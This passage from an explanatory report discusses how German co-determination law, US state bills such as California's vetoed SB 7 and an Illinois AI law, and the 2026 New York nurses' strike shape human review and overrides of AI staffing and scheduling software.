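Employees in a German workplace with at least five permanent staff can elect a works council. Section 87 of the Works Constitution Act gives the council a right of co-determination over when the working day starts and ends and how hours are spread over the week. The employer needs the council's agreement, and if the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides. The same section covers technical systems for monitoring workers' behaviour or performance. German courts apply it to any system capable of such monitoring,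 even if the employer doesn't plan to use it that way.

A staffing tool with an override log can therefore need the council's agreement for both the rosters and the log. The council could accept the log on condition that the company uses it to improve the software and not to appraise staff. Almog's experiment supports such a condition. The employer must also tell the council about plans to use AI, and the council can bring in an expert to assess it.

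Co-determination can restrict a manager's changes to a roster as much as the software's. Once the works council has agreed to a roster, a manager who moves an employee from Saturday to Sunday may need its consent too. An override that would count as human oversight under the AI Act could then breach the council's rights. The employer and the council can avoid this by agreeing in advance which changes managers may make alone, such as arranging cover for someone who is ill.

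Many German workplaces have no council, and their staff have to rely on the weaker duty of notice in Article 26.

### US state bills and the nurses' strikes

In the United States, rules on automated management come mostly from states and tend to deal with notice, discrimination and dismissal. In 2025, California's legislature passed a broader bill, SB 7, the No Robo Bosses Act. It would have required employers to tell workers in writing about automated systems used for decisions such as scheduling. It would also have barred employers from relying solely on such a system to discipline or dismiss workers, and required a person to review the system's output whenever it was the main basis for the decision. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that October, objecting that its notice rules would cover even harmless tools.

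Even SB 7 would have required notice but not human review for an ordinary roster, and it would not have given store managers a right to change one. A narrower Illinois law, in force since January 2026, forbids employers to use AI that discriminates in employment decisions and requires them to notify workers when they use AI for those decisions. It doesn't give managers the power to override AI decisions either.

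Some unions have tried to get more through bargaining. Nurses from the New York State Nurses Association went on strike in the winter of 2026, mainly over familiar issues such as pay, but many also carried signs against AI, including one that read "Ask for a real nurse" (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals*). Their parent union, National Nurses United, objects to how hospitals have used AI, including in record systems that help decide when patients go home and how many staff a ward needs, but it doesn't reject AI altogether.

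The union supports its position with a survey in which a significant share of its members disagreed with AI-generated risk assessments and handover notes. The survey is evidence of distrust, but it can't show whether the nurses or the software were right. The signs are evidence of what nurses wanted, but Mills Rodrigo doesn't report any AI terms in the contracts that followed the strike.

The union's main demand, a legal limit on the number of patients per nurse, would change the role of staffing software without mentioning AI. With a limit of four, a ward with 24 patients would need six nurses. If the software recommended five, nobody would have to override it or explain why, because five would be illegal. The limit would also prevent a good forecast from saving money on a quiet night when five nurses would be enough.

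Nurses have to judge each sepsis alert or risk score, so a limit on patient numbers doesn't help with these. A contract could instead guarantee time to check the output and protect nurses from discipline for a reasonable decision, whether or not they followed the software. If it protected only nurses who overrode the software, those who followed it and turned out to be wrong could still be blamed.
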